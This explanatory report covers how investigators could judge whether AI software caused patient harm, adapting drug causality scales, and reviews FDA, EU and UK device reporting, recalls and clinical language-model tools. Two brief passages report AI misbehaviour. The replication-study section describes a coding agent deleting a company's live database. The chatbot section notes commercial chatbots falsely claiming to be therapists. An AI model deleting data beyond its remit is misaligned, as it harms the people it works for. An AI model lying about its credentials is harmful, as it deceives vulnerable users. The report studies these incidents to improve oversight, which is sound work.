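A link between a drug and an event is rated "certain" if the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the patient responded plausibly when the drug was stopped. The event must also be a specific, recognised medical phenomenon and, if doubt remains, should have returned when the patient took the drug again. A "probable" link requires reasonable timing, a reasonable response to stopping the drug and no likely alternative cause, but the patient need not have taken the drug again. A link is "possible" if something else could equally explain the event, and "unlikely" if the timing makes a link improbable and other explanations are plausible. A report is "conditional" while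 assessors wait for more data, and "unassessable" if the information is inadequate and nobody can add to it.

The Naranjo scale, from the University of Toronto, uses points to rate how likely it is that a drug caused an event. LiverTox, an American government reference on drug-induced liver injury, reproduces the scale's ten questions. An event that followed the drug adds 2 points, and one that came before it subtracts 1. Improvement after stopping the drug adds 1. If the event returned on re-exposure, the score rises by 2, and if it didn't, the score falls by 1. Ruling out other causes adds 2, while finding one that could have caused the event on its own subtracts 1. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and anything lower "doubtful".

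Assessors do not always agree on the answers. In a study of 225 suspected liver injuries described in LiverTox, two reviewers using the scale agreed in only 45% of cases. Reports also lack much of the information needed to complete the scale. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), experts scored 1,562 pairs of drugs and events from 215 FDA reports. No pair gained or lost points for re-exposure to the drug, and only 16 gained a point for improvement after the drug was stopped. The experts rated 867 pairs doubtful, 685 possible, ten probable and none definite.

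The cause of the amoxicillin reaction in the discharge summary case is much easier to judge. If hospital staff saw the reaction, the patient recovered after stopping the antibiotic, and nothing else could explain it, the reaction scores 8, or "probable". The scale also lets an assessor award the two points for re-exposure when the link is well known and re-exposing the patient would be unethical, which raises the score to 10, or "definite". WHO-UMC gives penicillin anaphylaxis as an example of an event specific enough for a confident judgement.

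That settles the role of the antibiotic. To establish the software's role, an investigator also has to determine whether it dropped the allergy and whether the missing allergy led to the prescription.

### Timing and withdrawal

Timing is easier to establish for software than for most drugs. If a draft reportedly omitted a patient's allergy and the vendor has kept its logs, the investigator can check whether the allergy was in the record before the software produced the draft, whether the software passed it to the model, and whether it was missing from the output. If a nurse entered the allergy an hour after the draft was produced, the software would not be at fault.

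The time between output and harm is less useful for judging cause with language models than with drugs. A reaction long after the last dose is usually less likely to be due to the drug, because the body has cleared it. A model's faulty summary stays unchanged in the family doctor's files, so it is just as dangerous three years later.

Withdrawing a language model is a poor test of whether it caused harm in a single case. If a hospital has already sent a summary that omits a patient's allergy, switching off the software neither corrects the summary nor reverses the patient's reaction. Withdrawal is more useful across the whole hospital, which could check whether fewer summaries omit allergies in the months after it turns the tool off. Doctors writing by hand forget allergies too, so the hospital would have to count the omissions in both periods.

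### Re-exposure by rerunning the prompt

WHO-UMC notes that giving a patient a suspect drug again is rarely ethical, but that objection does not apply to rerunning a logged prompt. If a draft left out a patient's allergy, the log already shows the omission. Investigators can rerun the prompt to find out how readily the error recurs and why.

An investigator can look for the cause of an error by changing one thing and running the prompt again. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication choices, did this with 137 cases in which one of two Gemini models had selected a drug from the patient's allergy list. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt removed the error in 117 cases (85%). The models had evidently been given the necessary information but failed to use it in a long prompt. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if the prompt had been rerun unchanged, because the test selected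 cases in which a model had just failed.

A control group helps show whether a suspected cause produced the harm in a report. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents involving AI agents and paired each one with a copy that lacked only the suspected cause. They defined the effect of the cause as the probability of harm with it minus the probability without it. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database, which the tests also used. Current models destroyed the data in about half of the rebuilt sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. Across all the replications, the five models' error rates ranged from 18% to 33% with the suspected cause present and never exceeded 1% without it.

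This combines two of Naranjo's questions, one about re-exposure and one about placebo. Wang and colleagues tested current models and did not have the companies' logs, so their results show that a cause can produce the harm, but not that it did so in the original incident. A vendor with full logs could find stronger evidence of what caused the original incident.

For the discharge summary, the investigator might produce 100 drafts from the stored input and 100 from a copy with the allergy list moved to the end. Suppose that the allergy is missing from 30 drafts in the first set and one in the second. Moving the list then reduces the omission rate by 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29, which also gives the vendor a promising fix. The investigator should check the drafts with a simple search for the word "penicillin" rather than with a language model. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that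 language models asked to review clinical notes did little better than chance at noticing omissions.

Rerunning a prompt may not reproduce the original output, even with the temperature set to zero, which is meant to make the model always choose its most likely next word. Cloud providers process many customers' requests together, and the mix can slightly alter the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical when the lab used software that removes this effect. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports the same instability in models that a hospital could run on its own machines, when other requests were running at the same time.

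Customers often can't control the randomness in a model's responses. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that its interface to Amazon's Bedrock service offered no way to set the seed, the starting number for a model's random choices, and that one Claude model rejected the temperature setting. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating AI agents, would log the seed, the sampling settings, the model version and every response from outside tools. Where an exact replay is still impossible, it calls for repeated runs and a range of estimates. That range can be wide. Wang and colleagues calculate that if none of 30 runs shows the error, its true rate could still be as high as about 11%.

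The model that produced the error may also no longer be available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked 15 models about two months after using them in a study and found that ten were no longer available. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, but as little as two weeks for a preview version. A developer can also put a different model behind an existing name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) records that Google did this, though it documented the change. The amoxicillin reaction came three weeks after the summary, probably soon enough to rerun the same model. If it had taken two years, the investigator would probably have had to test a successor, which might not make the same mistake. Regulators could require developers to keep retired models available for investigations,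 or vendors could use downloadable models and keep their own copies.

### Other causes

Ruling out other causes is often the hardest part of assessing a drug. When Lopez and colleagues compared the experts' scores with those a person had assigned using AI-generated evidence, the scores agreed least on whether there were other causes. Ruling out other causes matters for software too. Wang and colleagues found a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error.

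In the discharge summary case, most of the possible causes leave traces. The investigator can find the step at which the allergy disappeared by comparing the record, the model's input, the draft and the signed version.

The hospital doctor's failure to notice the omission is harder to classify, but it fits the description of a risk factor well. Under LiverTox's instructions, a risk factor is not an alternative cause. Naranjo's question is also about causes that could have produced the event on their own, and signing the draft unread would have done no harm if it had included the allergy. A licensed professional handles almost every output in medicine, law and finance before it affects a client. If each missed error counted as another cause, assessors would take points off the software's score in nearly every case, and vendors could blame the user every time. The medical board may still need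 to review the doctor's conduct.

The family doctor's part is less certain. If his own records also listed the allergy and he prescribed amoxicillin anyway, a correct summary might have made no difference. The investigator cannot test this by asking him to decide again, because he now knows the outcome. She could give the same case to other doctors and include the allergy in the summary for only half of them, but that would be worth the expense only for a serious and repeated problem. Usually she will have to rely on his account and his records.

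The remaining Naranjo questions vary in usefulness. There are earlier reports of the same error, since the study of AI reviewers also found that missing or wrong allergy and medication details were the largest group of failures in 565 AI-written clinical notes. The question about a previous reaction in the same patient becomes one about a previous omission by the same software at the same hospital. To test the equivalent of a higher dose, the investigator could lengthen the patient's record and see whether the allergy goes missing more often. The objective evidence is the stored draft, compared with the allergy list. Only the question about toxic levels in the blood has no sensible counterpart.

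Adding up the points would still be a mistake, because their weights were chosen for drugs and nobody has tested them on software. The WHO-UMC categories are more useful if the investigator applies them to each link in the causal chain. If the logs are complete, the software's omission of the allergy is certain. If the family doctor had no other record of the allergy and says he relied on the summary, the link between the omission and the prescription is probable. The whole chain is then at most probable. While the investigator waits for the vendor's logs, the report is conditional, and if the vendor has deleted them, the software's part in the harm may be unassessable.

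## How medical device reporting works and what it has recorded about AI

Regulators treat some medical software as a medical device, like a pacemaker or an infusion pump, so its makers have to report harm much as drug companies do. The device rules suit software better than the drug rules do in one respect, because they also cover faults that have hurt nobody but could seriously hurt someone if they happened again. Even so, the American device database holds little useful information about AI, because the people who see the faults mostly have no duty to report them, and the reports that do arrive often leave out basic facts.

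### Who has to report in the United States

Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations sets out the American reporting duties, and FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* summarises them. A "user facility" is a hospital, a nursing home or an outpatient centre for surgery, diagnosis or treatment, but not a doctor's private office.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
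| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need urgent action to protect public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
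| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 work days |
| User facility | Malfunctions | Voluntary | None |

User facilities also send the FDA a yearly summary of their death and injury reports.

The deadlines run from the day the organisation "becomes aware" of the event. According to eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803*, a hospital becomes aware when its medical personnel obtain information, from any source, that reasonably suggests the device may have contributed to the event. A manufacturer generally becomes aware when any of its employees obtains such information. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* then requires the manufacturer to investigate the event, evaluate its cause and obtain any information the hospital left out. If the manufacturer can't complete the report, it must explain why and describe what it tried.

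Suppose the tool that drafted the faulty discharge summary is a medical device. The patient's allergic reaction was life-threatening, which makes it a serious injury. If the hospital's staff connect the reaction with the summary, they have 10 work days to tell the vendor, and the vendor then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA. The agency should therefore receive a report about the software within about six weeks, while the drug company's report on the same reaction could take fourteen months.

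A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The manufacturer must report a malfunction if it would be "likely" to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Suppose a pharmacist notices the missing allergy in time and the hospital complains to the vendor. The vendor would have to report the malfunction even though nobody was hurt, because the next patient might die. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* interprets "likely" broadly, treating a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence "is not remote".

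The rule therefore covers near misses, provided the manufacturer hears of them. However, some manufacturers may send the FDA quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classed 552 of 903 AI devices as eligible for summary reporting. A summary saves work when a thousand pumps fail in the same way, but for a language model it could omit input details that an investigator needs.

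### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Regulation 2017/745, as adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to plan their surveillance before they sell a device. Articles 83 and 84 require a system for gathering data on the device throughout its life and a written plan for running that system. Under Article 85, makers of the lowest-risk devices summarize the results in a surveillance report. Under Article 86, makers of other devices prepare periodic safety update reports, every year for the higher-risk classes and at least every two years for the intermediate class, IIa.

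Under Article 87, a manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if it involves a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days if it involves a serious threat to public health. An incident is serious if it led to such harm or could have, so European law covers near misses too. The manufacturer must also report its field safety corrective actions, the European term for recalls and similar fixes.

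Article 88 has no equivalent in the American table above. It requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not individually serious, if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. Suppose a drafting tool normally gets a follow-up date wrong in 10 of every 10,000 summaries, and in 50 after an update. Each error may be trivial, but such a jump would almost never happen by chance. To notice it, the manufacturer needs to know how many summaries the tool has written, which individual American reports do not record.

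Great Britain has had similar rules since 16 June 2025, including surveillance plans, periodic reports, trend reports and a 15-day limit for most serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The British regulator has also published guidance for software makers. According to Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*, the regulator advises that incidents involving software may not be obvious and that the most likely harm is indirect. The discharge summary fits this description because the software had no direct contact with the patient.

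These legal duties fall on manufacturers. For British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, a document from the Royal College of Radiologists, recommends that each department put one named person in charge of monitoring and notify the College when it deploys a new AI device. With a list of who uses what, which individual deployers lack, the College could contact every affected department when one of them finds a fault.

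The public can see less about device problems in Europe than in the United States. The FDA publishes the problem reports themselves, including those that led to no action. For Europe, Ren and colleagues had to collect safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users what they are doing about a problem, from the websites of regulators in 18 countries. They matched 909 notices to the 903 AI devices in their study. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant notices, 179 remained, concerning 39 devices.

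### What the FDA's reports contain

Those reports are in MAUDE, the device database that the FDA is moving into its new Adverse Event Monitoring System. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, account for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this seems inconsistent with their table, in which the four largest product codes account for 82%. Most AI devices have no reports. Ren and colleagues found MAUDE reports for only 52 of the 903 devices they studied.

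Babic and colleagues stress that a product with many reports isn't necessarily a bad one, because its maker may report more diligently. Many of the glucose meter's reported malfunctions were mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports often lack basic facts. The event date is missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports for devices in general. The reporter's occupation is missing from 30% of the AI reports, compared with 13% for devices in general. None of the AI reports gives the event's location. Some manufacturers tried to find out more and failed. For example, the glucose meter's maker recorded that one customer refused to troubleshoot and that others never replied.

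The category assigned to an event can also mislead researchers who count deaths and injuries without reading the narratives. Both deaths in the data were of people who used the glucose meter, and neither report contained any reason to blame the device. An "injury" attributed to HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow to the heart from scans, followed a false negative that the company traced to a human analyst.

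More recent figures have the same weakness. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026), found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many listed products are machines that include some AI, so a report may have nothing to do with the AI. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 entries on the list and classes 399 of them as imaging systems, such as scanners and ultrasound machines.

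Reuters' most alarming example is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its maker added AI, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The rise deserves investigation, but nobody has published how many operations used TruDi in each period, and lawsuits can increase the number of reports, as they did for tenofovir.

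An absence of reports is also hard to interpret. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists ten categories of stand-alone AI software, covering 244 authorised devices, with no adverse event reports or recalls, although Babic and colleagues' table has two reports in one of those categories, software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. Those two reports hardly affect the finding. Hardian Health considers it implausible that nobody uses the products or that they never fail, and concludes that neither users nor manufacturers are reporting. This is probably correct, because even very accurate software will miss some cancers if enough hospitals use it.

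The AI in these studies mostly reads scans and sensor signals, and none of the evidence is directly about language models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. The same reporting rules would apply to a language model that counted as a device, though information it left out would probably be harder to notice than a wrong glucose reading.

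### Late reports

Manufacturers send more than 95% of the device reports that the FDA receives, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Many of these reports are late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study led by Alexander Everhart of Washington University, which examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports on all kinds of devices from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% within 30 days, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

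About 600,000 reports, or 14%, definitely missed the deadline. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of these, so a regulator could fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports is probably too high, because it includes 685,094 with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

Six months is a long delay for an infusion pump, but the same pump is usually still available to examine, whereas a language model that its developer has retired is not.

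Clinicians could fill some of the gaps, but few do. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about medical devices. About 45% of respondents had encountered an adverse event involving a device, and about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, and the two figures come from partly different groups, so the difference between them is approximate.

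### Recalls without reports

Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found neither an FDA report nor a European safety notice. If reports worked as an early warning, recalled devices would usually have at least one. The search by product name may have missed some reports or notices. In other cases the manufacturer may have found the fault through its own tests, which would be good for patients but suggests that the public record adds little.

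*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, counting each combination of device and recall number separately. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices the FDA cleared by the same route. That route generally requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and doesn't require a trial on patients.

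It is unclear whether testing devices before sale prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues found higher odds of recall for devices with no reported clinical validation (odds ratio 2.8, interval 1.6 to 4.7). In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The link weakened once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Devices whose study information was missing had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.52 is compatible with no effect.

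Software updates complicate all these counts. A manufacturer can correct a fault for every customer overnight, and Lee and colleagues left out updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. Under American law (eCFR), manufacturers also don't have to report corrections that improve a device's performance without reducing a risk to health or remedying a violation. An update that stops a tool from omitting allergies from its summaries reduces a risk to health, so the exemption shouldn't apply. But the vendor first decides how to describe the update, and a description such as "improved summaries" would attract little attention.

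### Wrong answers from software that works as designed

A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if its device may have contributed to it, even if the device did not malfunction. The rule expressly counts user error and inadequate labelling as ways a device can contribute. Whether the device malfunctioned therefore matters mainly for near misses, where the term "malfunction" fits AI poorly.

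Babic and colleagues describe a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If she turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly wrong, but the reporting system receives individual results, none of which proves the error.

The same problem arises with a language model when its vendor promises only an average level of accuracy. Suppose the labelling for a drafting tool states that its summaries include 99% of recorded allergies. In 10,000 summaries for patients with one allergy each, 100 omissions would be within the specification. The vendor could argue that none of them is a malfunction, although any one could kill a patient. If there were 300 omissions, the tool would be failing its specification, but this could only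 be detected by checking many summaries, because each omission would look the same as those the specification allows.

The definition of a malfunction also covers failure to "otherwise perform as intended", and a discharge summary is surely intended to list allergies. On that reading, every omission is a malfunction. Companies seem to differ on how broadly they interpret this. HeartFlow reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives to the FDA. Hardian Health counted 137 reports in HeartFlow's category and none in a category of 32 products used to look for signs of cancer. A regulator could settle this for language models by listing errors that always count as malfunctions, whatever the average accuracy, and a missing drug allergy would be an obvious first entry.

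Performance can also worsen without any fault in the software. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes how changes in patients, scanners and diseases alter the images that a radiology model receives. A hospital could cause a similar change in a drafting tool's input by moving the allergy list to another part of the patient record. Babic and colleagues note that such a change isn't an adverse event, so the FDA's forms have no place for it. They propose that manufacturers report quarterly on changes to the training data or the conditions of use. But a manufacturer can only report the changes it knows about, and the hospital might not think to mention a new record layout.

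### Errors that clinicians correct

If the hospital doctor notices the missing allergy and types it in, the patient gets the best outcome, but the error goes unreported. The hospital has no duty to report malfunctions, and a doctor in a private office has no duty to report anything under Part 803. The vendor must report a dangerous malfunction once one of its employees becomes aware of it, but in this case nobody has told the vendor.

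*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. The advice appeared in the final record in 67 cases. It did not appear in the other 48 or so, presumably often because the clinician rejected it, and a search for harmed patients would never find those errors. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that investigators attributed to the tool. Near misses also rarely appear in American device reports. The paper cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices with machine learning, of which 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses.

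A report button beside the draft would save the doctor time and change the vendor's legal position. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in a device, and manufacturers must evaluate every complaint to see whether it is reportable. A doctor who clicks a button marked "allergy missing" has made a complaint, which she would not do by only correcting the draft. The button would bring near misses under the existing rules, so a vendor might prefer not to offer one.

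The vendor may already hold the evidence, since it could compare its drafts with the versions that doctors signed. But under Part 803, a vendor becomes aware only when an employee acquires the information, so one that never examines its logs might never become aware. This gives it an advantage over a careful competitor, which would have to report what it found in its own logs. Regulators could remove this advantage by requiring vendors to review a sample of corrections.

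Hospitals can also study corrected errors themselves. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a version of the meetings at which doctors review deaths and complications, to cover near misses involving AI and events in which the AI's role is plausible but uncertain. A hospital would learn a good deal about its own tools this way, but others using the same product would benefit only if someone shared the findings.

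### Which version was running

The FDA normally assesses a device at one point in time, and a significant change needs a new submission. This suits AI poorly because manufacturers expect to update it often. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their original submission. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and an assessment of their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device stays safe and effective. A plan can also require the manufacturer to update the labelling or notify users. The FDA published its final, non-binding guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025.

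Under such a plan, a product keeps its name and authorisation while its behaviour changes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns against assuming that evidence for one version supports a modified one. The same caution applies to adverse event reports. Analysts can learn little about the current version from ten reports of missing allergies from before an update, and mixing them with later reports could hide a new fault or make an old one seem unresolved.

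Under the plan, the manufacturer should at least have a record of what it changed and when. An investigator who knew the date of an event could then look up the software version in use. But about a third of AI device reports give no date, and updates are common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a finding that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices in one study had changed software version. A reference number on every output would let the vendor find the version even when the report has no date.

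Change control plans may be harder to write for products built on somebody else's language model. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* points out that a plan requires a documented process for training and updating the model, which developers often don't disclose for closed models they run on their own servers. A vendor can plan changes to its own instructions and retrieval software, but it can't describe in advance a model update that the developer hasn't announced. The vendor could insist on a fixed version of the model and test each successor before switching, but only until the developer retires the old version.

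Ben (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, argues that change control plans and similar tools do not in themselves specify who must respond when experience shows that a product no longer fits clinical reality. If summaries start omitting allergies after a planned update, the hospital may be the first to notice, and the vendor may be the only one able to restore the old version. The plan should therefore name a contact at the vendor for the hospital to call and state how quickly the vendor must switch back.

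## Clinical language models inside and outside device rules

A tool that drafts discharge summaries probably isn't a medical device. The FDA regulates software based on its medical function, not on whether it contains AI, and clinical documentation may fall outside its authority, according to the law firm Hall Render's analysis, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). If so, even if a summary omitted an allergy and the patient died, neither the vendor nor the hospital would have to report the omission under the device rules.

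### Who must report what

American device law divides clinical uses of language models roughly as follows.

| Use | Status | Who must report an error under device law |
|---|---|---|
| Software that the FDA has cleared, such as an insulin dosing app | Device | The manufacturer, and hospitals after a death or serious injury |
| Suggestions to a professional who can check the basis for them | Often exempt | Nobody, if exempt |
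| Drafting notes and summaries | Probably not a device | Nobody, if not a device |
| General chatbots asked for medical advice | Outside FDA oversight at present | Nobody |

Drug reports and medical boards remain available, but neither route obliges anyone to tell the vendor.

The second row depends on an exclusion that Congress wrote into device law for some decision support software. The FDA updated its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency considers, among other things, whether the software supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An assistant that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline behind it has a fair chance of qualifying. Reviewing the basis works reasonably well for catching bad reasoning, which a doctor can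 see and reject, but badly for catching omissions, because the basis shown won't include an allergy that the software failed to retrieve.

A chatbot can also cross the line into device regulation during a conversation. It may start with general information about chest pain and end by telling the user to stay at home. In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA observed that such conversations can become more directive over time, and that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily make an answer less directive. The paper did not settle which functions count as devices, which Covington considers a critical omission for many developers.

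Companies have good reason to keep their products outside FDA device rules, so language models are spreading fastest where nobody has to report their errors. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. In 2024 the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA.

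General chatbots are the least supervised. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. If a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice at home, no professional has seen that advice, and her doctor may never learn it came from a chatbot.

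The FDA is testing a middle course in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts some digital health companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data on real use. One participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. If the companies publish their failures as well as their successes, the pilot could produce better evidence about a talking AI than any clearance has so far.

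### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

UpDoc, a diabetes app, comes closest to being an authorised language model for patients. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, its maker announced on 25 June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical device software with patient-facing language models. The company describes a platform on which clinicians can deploy AI agents that connect to health records and carry out care tasks.

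The FDA's own description of the product is much narrower and doesn't use the words "language model". Its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (K253281) describes a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking, or through a connected meter. The software then uses the clinician's rule to calculate the dose.

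The clearance was also six months old when the company announced it. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry gives the decision date as 23 December 2025, 85 days after the application arrived, and classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The FDA judged it substantially equivalent to an older insulin product, the d-Nav System. The summary marks both non-clinical performance and clinical studies "Not applicable". The company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but the summary gives no figure for how often the app misunderstands what a patient tells it.

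Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, which assumes that the announcement refers to this clearance, describes the product as a conversational interface around a clinician's protocol. One of UpDoc's patents supports this description, as it covers a system in which a language model holds the conversation and a separate clinical algorithm sets the dose. In September 2026, however, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The spokesperson's statement and Innolitics' account can both be true if the FDA regards the conversation merely as a way to enter data.

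UpDoc's fixed dosing rule prevents the model from inventing a dose, but it can't protect a patient from a misheard reading. If she says her blood sugar was 115 and the app records 150, the app will apply the rule correctly to the wrong number and may give her too much insulin. Because UpDoc is a device, its maker would at least have to report a serious injury.

The FDA also accepted a change control plan for UpDoc. According to the summary, the plan covers six categories of change, though only five are listed. These include new languages, new ways of entering data, and a different maximum dose. Each change must keep the dosing logic fixed, and data imported from a new source must match manual entries exactly. The list does not include replacing the language model. If the model's developer retired it, UpDoc's maker would have to decide whether switching to another model needed a new submission,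 which the published plan does not address.

### Errors in clinics and hospitals

Open-ended tools have many more opportunities for error than UpDoc, and reading records is a better way to find their errors than waiting for reports. In the Kenyan study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, the final record contained harmful advice in 4.6% of visits. If an American clinic used a similar assistant as exempt decision support, device law would not require the clinic to report such errors. The rate may differ at other clinics because it depends on the model, the patients and the clinicians' skill.

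The later trial, which found no significant difference in treatment failure, doesn't contradict this, because two weeks is too short for some harms to appear. A regulator with only the trial's results could conclude that the assistant was safe enough and miss a recurring error that the vendor could easily fix.

For note-writing tools, allergy and medication details are the obvious thing to check first, since they accounted for the largest group of failures in the AI-written notes mentioned earlier. A hospital can compare these details with its own allergy and medication lists without a regulator's permission or the vendor's help.

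A hospital's incident system can take reports about any kind of event, including errors by software that isn't a device, but those reports can be hard to find later. Staff would probably file the amoxicillin reaction under medication errors and mention the family doctor, the antibiotic and the allergy. A search for AI incidents would miss the report unless the form included a question about whether AI drafted any of the documents involved. Adding that question would be an easy fix, but staff could answer it only if AI-drafted documents were labelled.

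### The FDA's ideas for monitoring after sale

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 is its fullest treatment of generative AI so far, though it contains 26 questions but no rules. Its most important suggestion is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The reasoning is that nobody can test every conversation in advance, so some of the evidence has to come from use.

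Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly favours requiring less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. A study before sale measures one version of a product on one group of patients, and the company must pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring costs money only while the product is selling, and it can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to the companies that would benefit, but the argument doesn't depend on its commercial interest.

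Patients bear the extra risk while the evidence is collected. The trade therefore depends on good monitoring, and the record of device reporting gives little reason for confidence. The FDA may also not go through with it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the agency has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz adds that the ideas for controlling devices after sale may require new legal powers, a question the FDA expressly leaves open.

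In repeat benchmarking, the manufacturer would run the finished product through a set of standard tests before sale, then repeat them periodically and after any change to see whether the scores had fallen. The proposed tests check, among other things, whether the product recognises an emergency, identifies when a drug is unsafe for a patient, and answers consistently when a question is reworded. Because the inputs stay the same, a sudden drop in scores points to a change in the software. Innolitics has proposed running such tests every night, which could expose an unannounced update by the model developer.

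The FDA recognises that public test sets may have leaked into a model's training data, become too easy, or never represented real patients. A fixed test also can't detect a change at the hospital. If the hospital moves its allergy list to another part of the record, the product will keep its old score while its summaries of real patients' records get worse.

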